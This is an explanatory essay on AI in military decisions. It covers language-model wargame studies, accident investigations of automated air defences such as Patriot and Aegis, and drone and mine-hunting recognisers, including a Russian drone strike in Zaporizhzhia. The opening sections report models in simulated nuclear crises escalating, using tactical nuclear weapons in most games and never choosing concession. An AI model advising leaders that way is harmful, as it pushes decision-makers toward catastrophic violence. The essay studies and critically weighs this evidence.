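Since 2024, researchers have also run experiments in which large language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots, take the role of national leaders or their advisers. The model reads a description of a crisis and selects a policy. These experiments test advice or strategy rather than weapon control, so the model does not interpret radar, aim weapons or react within the time a missile attack allows for a decision.

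*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider et al., 2024) describes simulated conflicts with five models. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* lists them as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. All five escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended towards arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

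Two other studies from 2024 compared models with people. One of them, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al.), gave 107 national security experts and simulated players a crisis in the Taiwan Strait that involved a new AI weapon. After the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, players had to recommend a response. The study found considerable agreement between people and models, but Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, stresses in a later summary that the models were significantly more aggressive.

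The other comparison had the opposite result. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game in which an AI system playing the American National Security Council signalled that it aimed to minimise confrontation, and the team playing China attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The China team backed down against a human council that seemed readier to fight. The AI council's caution may have invited the attack, but Americans played China, and the difference could be due to chance because there was only one comparison.

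In a larger study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once. On every turn, each side announced an intention and separately chose an action from a list of 30, without knowing the other's choice. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

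| Model | Wins–losses without a deadline | Wins–losses with a deadline | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | One, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | Two, both through simulated accidents |

The win–loss columns leave out the games that models played against themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved concession or surrender, even when losing.

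GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, chose a broad nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. The deadline was a known last turn, which gave the model a reason to gamble but didn't reduce its time to calculate, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of machine speed. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the story.

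Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that unintended escalation occurred in 86% of the games, and blames the models for going further than their own reasoning recommended. The figure more likely reflects the accidents that Payne's program inserted at random.

It is not yet clear whether the models or the rules produced the nuclear strikes. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear-armed states in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They turned to nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves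 explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, changing those two features separately. This would be inexpensive and should be done before anyone claims that language models generally tend to escalate.

Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that when a language model also acts as umpire, its words determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. An error by the umpire could then look like a discovery about war. Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI advisers, but would keep the results out of military planning and policy unless an auditable safety case supports them.

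### People, defences and the pace of war

People escalate too. In the human crisis games described in CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt "a natural pull to escalate" in every scenario, although they expected little advantage from it. The Long Term Strategy Group (2014) ran a simulation with human players in which China seized two Japanese islands. The United States was reluctant to fight at first, then committed fully after Chinese missile attacks. Researchers need to know what people would have done in the same scenario without machines before they can attribute an escalation to the machines.

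Automated defence may reduce the pressure to strike first. If a fleet can shoot down missiles that arrive with seconds of warning, its commander can wait to see whether an attack is real instead of attacking as a precaution. Horowitz and his co-authors accept that autonomy, used properly, could give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis. In one small example from the RAND game, China did not react when the allies put their missile defences on automatic. An old objection is that a good defence also protects a country from retaliation after it strikes first.

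Sacks describes a similar benefit from an autonomous naval blockade that attacks any foreign vessel crossing a known line. The blockade deters most reliably if its weapons behave predictably and the other side knows they do. Learning makes both conditions harder to meet because an update can change how the weapons behave, and an opponent has no good way to inspect the new version.

Nuclear launch is the decision governments are least likely to delegate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to do so, and that the danger is that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed will lead people to choose war. Payne and Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher whom Jacobs also quotes, agree that governments are unlikely to hand over the decision soon, but worry that leaders will rely on AI advice when time is short. The language-model games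 are most relevant to that reliance on AI advice.

Most wars also move much more slowly than software. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres, however quickly a computer ordered the flight, and armies need fuel, ammunition and repairs. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, notes in a summary of the interview that logistics limits physical war in a way that it does not limit cyberwarfare, which already runs at machine speed. A flash war is therefore easier to imagine between computer networks, or between forces already within range of each other, than across a whole front.

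Politics slows things further. Scharre expects people will still have to suffer and die before wars end, because destroying machines may not persuade a government to give up. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise sees much hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence. But a short exchange between machines could kill the first people in a crisis. Leaders might then have hours or days to decide how to respond, while facing public demands for retaliation that did not exist before the exchange.

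## Accident investigations of automatic air defences

Air defences operated at machine speed for decades before weapons used machine learning. The US Army fielded Patriot, its main surface-to-air missile system, in January 1984, and the versions used in Iraq in 2003 classified radar tracks by rules that engineers had written. When such a system shoots at the wrong aircraft, machine learning cannot be the cause, so the investigation shows the effects of speed and automation without it. Such investigations also cover trained crews who believed their lives were at stake.

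### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

Patriot's computers display their classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. That night the crew saw the icon for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's own signal, coming directly towards them. The software assigned that label based on flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because engineers had based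 them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado did not answer the query. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from other units, not that the machine chose targets.

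The crew had about one minute to decide. In the illustrative window model most reviews finish within a minute, so lack of time is only part of the explanation. The crew also had very little information to review, and none of it contradicted the icon. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had no way of knowing that the label would probably soon change.

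US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot commanders wanted an additional check before anything else was fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how they arranged this check and why it failed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied the shootdowns for the Army.

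Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must order the system to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders kept the automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the ballistic missile's predicted position, it switched to its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

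This arrangement formally kept a person in control because no missile could launch without a human order, but the director gave that order without knowing that it was an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight when there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. His objection seems fair, although the board was right that an abort was technically possible.

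### What the Army knew, and what it changed

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley notes that the tolerance for mistakes in a nuclear war would have been very high. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army first fielded it, crews had guidance not to use the automatic mode. Defence against ballistic missiles required that mode, because those engagements are too complex and too short for a person to control each step. Crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, though Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls, and the Army took that record as a reason to trust the automatic mode.

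In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against that trust. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley's account of his own foresight deserves some caution, but other evidence supports it. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied".

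The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even an excellent classifier gives unreliable alarms. One that recognised every missile and mislabelled only one friendly sortie in 10,000 would produce about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that took "99.99% accurate" to be the chance that an alarm is correct would trust the alarms too much.

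The same panel judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the attacking missiles caused no damage or loss of life. The automatic mode therefore worked as intended. The panel was more critical of the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war and had not been fixed.

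After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such approval, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. The order was never tested because no further missiles arrived.

The Army's lasting changes were more moderate. It added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and operators still moved to other posts before they became proficient. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred when tests of new software departed from the script. He considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", whatever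 the rules require of the operator. He still favours a high degree of automation against large missile attacks, where crews that intervene too often could be overwhelmed.

The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return when Patriot mistook it for a missile. Such findings count against the common assumption that autonomous weapons are safe in the air. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger's argument for human judgement in ground combat, describes the sky as "low-clutter, structured, and predictable".

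### Vincennes, Petrov and the Phalanx gun

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's automated combat system, Aegis, had tracked the aircraft correctly. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered data showing that the airliner climbed steadily along its assigned route and transmitted a civilian code. But crew members had reported that it was descending and transmitting a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters.

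The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The display also made it hard to see whether the aircraft was climbing, because operators had to compare successive altitude figures themselves. A few lines of fixed code could have made that comparison for them, and more automation of this kind might have saved the airliner.

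In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre when the satellite system signalled one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly begin with five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

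Petrov had several minutes, another source to compare with the satellites, and a reason to distrust them. The crew that shot down the Tornado arguably had a little time, but neither of the other advantages. But the story of Petrov's decision relies heavily on his own later interviews, in which he said he had been far from certain. It is also famous because he was right. If the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed the Soviet response.

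In February 1991, a ship's gun fired with even less human involvement, at a target no person had chosen. The gun was a Phalanx, a rapid-fire weapon that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. It is one of the close-range defences that current US policy exempts from senior review. During an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that serve as a decoy. The crew of the nearby frigate USS Jarrett had set its Phalanx to automatic mode, and the gun locked on to the chaff and fired. According to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War, four rounds hit the Missouri and injured nobody.

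### USS Gettysburg and the jets over Kuwait

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser mistook returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the timing from the Navy's investigation, published a year after the shootdown. The ship fired its two missiles within about a minute. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the battle watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

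No machine fired by itself here. The captain decided to shoot, and automation contributed by giving him a poor picture. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the faults:

- The ship's IFF had failed intermittently, and the people on watch did not know that it was not working.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had repeatedly dropped out.
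- The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems of its own.

The crew also believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and tagged the two jets as "unknown". Officials told reporters that the software problem affecting IFF existed across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

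Investigators still held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken as a whole, should have stopped him. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which resembles the automation bias seen in experiments. The ship had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor integrated training, cohesion and "forceful backup" as causes but does not mention the equipment, so anyone who read only that summary would think the shootdown was a purely human failure.

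People can just as easily blame automation too soon. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion* reports that Kuwait's Patriots were suspected first, until the Wall Street Journal's sources said that early findings pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data list the losses as friendly fire. No full inquiry appears to be public, but if the early findings hold, the pilot made the mistake.

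### The missing error rate

| Case | Who or what decided | Time to decide | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Petrov, who reported it as false | Several minutes | Satellites reported launches that had not happened |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain | About 220 seconds | Crew misread largely correct data |
| Jarrett's Phalanx, 1991 | Gun in automatic mode | No firm figure | Software took chaff for a target |
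| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew | About 60 seconds | Broad criteria, silent transponder, poor communications |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot in automatic mode, after an order to ready launchers | No firm figure | False track and a misunderstood setting |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain | No firm figure | Faulty IFF and data link, mistaken belief that both worked |

Six cases are too few to show how error depends on time, and three of them have no reliable figure for the time. They are also a biased sample, because armed forces investigate shootdowns but rarely publish anything about aircraft they correctly leave alone. The naval cases also lack a usable count of correct engagements. Air Force Times mentions more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy forces, but that is not a count of the Navy's decisions to fire.

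Patriot's record in 2003 comes closest to providing an error rate, but the rate depends on what the accidents are counted against. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The same two accidents amount to one per 20,500 coalition sorties. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in the millions, and at two million the rate would be one in a million. Because all three figures are accurate, critics and manufacturers can choose different ones to quote.

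None of the investigations measures how well the crews supervised the machine. That would require knowing how many friendly aircraft the software mislabelled without a missile being fired. If the software mislabelled ten aircraft and crews stopped eight engagements, human oversight caught 80% of the errors, but if it mislabelled only the two that were shot down, oversight caught none. The published record is compatible with either case. Armed forces could find out by counting the near misses in their systems' logs, if they kept them.

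### What a learned classifier would add

A classifier trained on recorded radar tracks might well have distinguished the descending Tornado from a missile better than Patriot's broad rules did. But friendly aircraft with failed transponders would be rare in its training data, so it could learn to treat a missing transponder signal as a sign of an enemy. A trained model would also have made the inquiry harder. The British board could identify the criteria the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones, whereas investigators of a trained model would have to run many similar tracks through it and infer why it had misclassified the aircraft. Retraining to fix the fault could introduce errors elsewhere, as Bansal and colleagues found with their hospital and loan models.

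In the F/A-18 case, a learned classifier would have started from the same false track. Unless its training had included similar interference, it might have labelled the track a ballistic missile with high confidence, giving the director more reason to ready his launchers. It would not have corrected his mistake about the firing mode. A learned model might have helped a little more in the Phalanx case, because engineers can train it to recognise chaff. But an opponent can respond with decoys that the model has not seen, and a fixed rule against firing towards a friendly ship's known position would have protected the Missouri without needing to recognise chaff.

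Training could also have taught the Soviet system not to mistake sunlight on clouds for missiles, but only after someone had recognised the problem. As Wiener had foreseen, there were no real nuclear attacks to train on. Petrov was suspicious of the warning partly because the system was new. Every retrained version is new in the same sense, but a crew that has seen years of correct warnings from earlier versions may not treat it that way.

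The Vincennes shootdown is the best case for a learned classifier. A model that labelled the climbing aircraft "airliner" would have contradicted the crew, and participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments usually changed their judgement when a machine gave a different answer. If the crew had done the same, the 290 people on the aircraft could have survived. On the Gettysburg, deferring to a model might have done harm, because a model trained with working IFF could have misread the missing replies and reported a wrong identification with high confidence. Engineers can reduce that risk by including equipment failures in the training data, but the crew would still need a warning that the IFF had stopped working.

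## Field evidence from drones and mine-hunting robots retrained on new data

If a recogniser's training data had no examples of a failed transponder or a new decoy, it can learn to handle one only after someone records examples and retrains it. Ukraine now retrains recognisers on footage from the front, and the US Navy retrains them on sonar images of the seabed. In the published accounts of both, people do the training between missions.

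### From footage to a new version

Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reported in spring 2026 that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones were in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage daily. Some of that footage reaches Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian Defence Ministry platform where approved companies can train and test models. Much of the platform's data comes from DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. The Record's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* reported in August 2026 that the collection held about 5 million images and video frames.

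That is a tiny part of what the drones film. At 30 frames a second, 9,000 drones recording at once would produce 5 million frames in under 20 seconds. The main obstacle is labelling. At ten seconds a frame, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to label 5 million. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that raw footage is plentiful but properly labelled and cleaned footage is not, and that the labels matter far more than the quality of the model.

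The choice of frames also affects what a recogniser learns. People can only label the trucks they notice, so the best-hidden trucks are the least likely to enter the training data. A recogniser trained on this data may improve most on vehicles that a human crew would have found anyway.

Engineers then train a new version, test it on footage not used in training, and load it onto the drones. For a weapon, an update may also need a fresh legal review. One model cannot do every job. Another National Guard developer, "Jack", said that spotting a Shahed long-range attack drone from far away is a different problem from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that thermal images at night differ from daylight video. More than 100 companies train on a second government collection, which contains recordings of aerial targets in different weather and light, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's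 *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. With so many developers, drones from different makers are likely to have different weak spots.

Meanwhile, the opponent adapts. Ukrainians in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition in Russian drones, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. A propane tank disguised this way may not resemble anything in the Russian training data, in which case the model has to be retrained on new images.

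A simple model shows how much the length of the cycle matters. Suppose the opponent changes its camouflage every *T* days, and each change defeats the recogniser until a new version arrives *D* days later. As long as *D* is shorter than *T*,

share of time the recogniser is up to date = 1 − *D*/*T*

If the camouflage changes every 30 days and an update takes six days, the recogniser is up to date 80% of the time. If an update takes six months, every version arrives long after the opponent has abandoned the camouflage it was trained on. But *D* also includes the time people need to notice the change and collect enough examples. If that adds ten days, the share falls to 47%, and halving the six days of training and distribution raises it only to 57%. The model's estimates are too low in one respect, because a recogniser trained on many kinds of camouflage may partly cope with the next.

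The Ukrainian announcements give no value for *D*. When Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, opened the data to allies in March 2026, he described millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights and said the collection was constantly updated. He did not say how many days pass before a drone at the front carries a model trained on the data.

Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that fresh data are valuable because old data become less useful as the fighting changes. Ukraine lets its partners train on the videos but not take them away, so a partner who leaves loses access to both the existing videos and new ones.

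Having many sensors does not guarantee a working retraining cycle. Steckler and Winter-Levy cite a US Navy technology chief who said that American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, of which the Navy captures "minuscule percentages". Russia has plenty of drones, but analysts quoted by Euromaidan Press think it is behind Ukraine in combining its data. One described the Russian systems as a patchwork that mostly serves higher commanders.

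### From navigation to the choice of target

Jamming is the main reason for putting such software on drones. It can cut a pilot's radio link and drown out the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position.

Visual navigation replaces satellite signals. The drone works out its position by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the terrain. If a crossroads appears 50 metres to the left of where it should be, the drone has drifted 50 metres to the right. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists day and night visual navigation among the systems in use at the front. The software does not choose targets, but an error can still bring the weapon to the wrong place. Shelling or snow can make the stored images out of date.

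Homing covers the "last mile", after a pilot has picked the target. The Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can finish an attack this way through heavy jamming, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, which summarises a New York Times report. Because a person has already pointed it at the target, the Bumblebee is semi-autonomous under the American definition. Charter 97's *AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026), retelling the same report, describes devices "capable of independently targeting and attacking", which could suggest instead that the machine picks the target. A Ukrainian start-up, NORDA Dynamics, sells add-on modules for cheap drones.

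A homing program can in principle follow a patch of the image without classifying it, but a drone that looks for its own target has to be trained to recognise a type of object.

The evidence for this last step is thinner. A Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed a test near Bakhmut, about two years before the report appeared, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying an investigation by New Scientist, reports that two Russian soldiers died and describes the test as a one-off. Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had more recently tested fully autonomous systems against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. Outsiders can hardly check that claim because Russia controls the territory.

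The strongest Russian case before July 2026 was the V2U, a one-way attack drone. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but no parts for communicating with an operator. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds that V2Us have been seen choosing targets independently and flying in coordinated groups, apparently with the help of visual markings on the aircraft. The missing communication parts are solid evidence that nobody steers the drone in flight. The sightings are weaker evidence that it chooses its own targets, because someone who sees a drone dive at a truck cannot tell whether a person entered the truck's position before launch.

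Firstpost, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position at night and decided among themselves when to strike. The account does not establish that they also chose the position.

### What the success figures count

Steckler and Winter-Levy write that a large percentage of drone missions fail because of jamming and other countermeasures, and that computer vision is rapidly improving the success rate. This is plausible, because losing a radio link does not stop a drone that no longer needs one. But they give no figure for the improvement, and the official figures in circulation measure other things.

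According to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, systems trained on its battlefield data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry runs the programme, so it has an interest in reporting good results. It is also unclear whether the 70% is a share of the targets the army found or of all the targets present. If the army found 1,000 targets in a month and the software helped with 700, the share of found targets would be 70%. If the army missed another 500, the software helped to identify only 47% of the targets present. The figure also excludes false alarms, so the software could have produced a few dozen wrong labels or several thousand while helping to identify the same 700 targets.

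The ministry also reports that one developer can automate 95% of the process of intercepting a drone. An interceptor with that much automation could still miss most of its targets, and the remaining 5% of the process might include the decision to attack.

Even a real hit rate depends on what is counted, as it did for Patriot. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with homing software and loses half of them before a pilot can mark a target. If 40 of the remaining 50 hit, the manufacturer can truthfully advertise an 80% hit rate, although only 40% of the drones launched hit a target. A fair test would compare the same type of drone with and without the software, in the same sector during the same weeks, count every launch, and have someone other than the manufacturer confirm the hits. No such independent count appears to be public.

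### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city 10 to 20 kilometres from the front. It hit a wall beside the station and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined wreckage told the newspaper that no person had controlled the end of the flight. In their reconstruction, as reported by Meduza, operators programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station, and when it got close, software trained to recognise certain objects picked the final target, probably the station's propane tanks. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider reported that the drone then failed to get round a building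 in its way.

The Molniya was a likely candidate for such an experiment. According to CSIS, civilian engineers outside the established arms industry developed it, and Russia began mass-producing it only after it had proved effective in battle. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026.

Much of the evidence comes from drones other than the one that killed the three people.

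| Evidence | The drone that killed three people | Other drones |
|---|---|---|
| Radio silence | Ukrainian investigators report no signals from its group of about six | The rest of the group was silent too |
| No control antennas | Reported by Ukrainian investigators | Also reported, including in wreckage found before 6 July |
| Nvidia computer | Reported, but the newspaper's article does not show this drone's wreckage | Reporters photographed one in each of two unexploded drones |
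| Stored terrain images and object categories | Accounts differ on whether they came from this drone | At least one module was unencrypted and readable |

The computer is a Jetson Orin, a small module that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the modules the reporters saw. The company says it does not sell them in Russia and cannot track resales.

The accounts are least clear about which drone the stored data came from. Meduza says the readable module was in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", although several drones struck the city. The Insider mentions computers in the wreckage of other drones and then refers to data on "the module". Rzeczpospolita does not say which drone the module came from. The accounts also disagree about the two unexploded drones, which Meduza says came from the same attack and Rzeczpospolita says came from earlier attacks.

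Some of this evidence does not prove that the drones pick their own targets. A drone without antennas may be following a preset route, as Rzeczpospolita notes. A small computer could be there only for visual navigation, which would also explain the terrain images. Ukrainian intelligence found the same type of module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, but this does not show that the missile picks its own targets either.

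The object categories are much stronger evidence. Ukrainian experts who read the code say it listed the kinds of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need such a list. What the software did on 6 July can still only be inferred from what it was able to do. The drone hit a wall, so the point of impact does not reveal what it was aiming at. A record of the recogniser's outputs during the flight could show this, but none appears to be public. The experts who interpreted the code are also from one side of the war, although reporters and Nvidia confirmed the hardware.

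The experts describe training before flight. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the system a preprogrammed tool that had been trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. If he is right, Russian engineers trained the recogniser on simulated scenes and loaded it before launch, which is offline learning. None of the accounts mentions software that kept training in flight. However, nobody outside Russia has seen the training records, so this account of the method is partly a deduction from the stored files.

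Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, believes the Russians are using the attacks to find mistakes and correct them. That would be retraining, but it is difficult with these drones because they have no transmitter to send back video, and those that fail to explode end up with Ukrainian investigators. Russian engineers would have to judge the results from other sources, such as reconnaissance drones or online pictures of the damage. They could learn little from a miss about whether the recogniser, the navigation or the steering had failed.

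Some retellings state the claim more firmly than the evidence supports. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a drone that "independently selected and struck a gas station" in one of the first confirmed cases of its kind. According to the investigators' reconstruction, people selected the station, and the drone never reached it. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) is more careful, saying that experts believe these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings hold up, the strike is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita includes her condition, but The Insider leaves it out.

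The software's part in the deaths is also narrower than the headlines suggest. Whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city endangered the people there, whichever part of the station it aimed at. Bubynets was trying to run away as the drone came towards her. The clearest loss of human control in this case is that there was no pilot with a video link, who might have seen her and turned the drone away. That would also have been true of a drone flying a preset route without recognition software.

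### Mine-hunting robots and Project AMMO

The most specific figures on retraining come from mine-hunting robots. In Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, set out to update the recognition software on underwater vehicles faster. The software separates possible mines from objects such as fish traps, and sailors then review the sonar images.

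The recognisers had trouble with new places as well as new mines. A DIU official told Bloomberg in 2024 that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from that off Hawaii. Before the project, the Navy could take six months to install a new version on the vehicles, and by then the vehicles might be working in another sea.

In the autumn of 2022 DIU hired five software companies to build tools for tracking, changing and redistributing the target-recognition models, while other contractors continued to develop the models themselves. The Navy tried the whole cycle in an exercise a year later. According to ExecutiveBiz, crews collected sensor data, developers trained new models on a wider range of threats, and the Navy sent the updated versions back to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a 97% cut in the time needed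 for an update, from six months to a few days.

The percentage is consistent with one company's figures. Domino Data Lab reports in *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* that the time needed to deploy a model fell from six months to six days, a cut of about 97%. Domino counts retraining time separately and says that it fell from 12 months to six days. If one step follows the other, a complete update takes about 12 days, down from a year and a half but twice as long as the six days in the company's headline figures.

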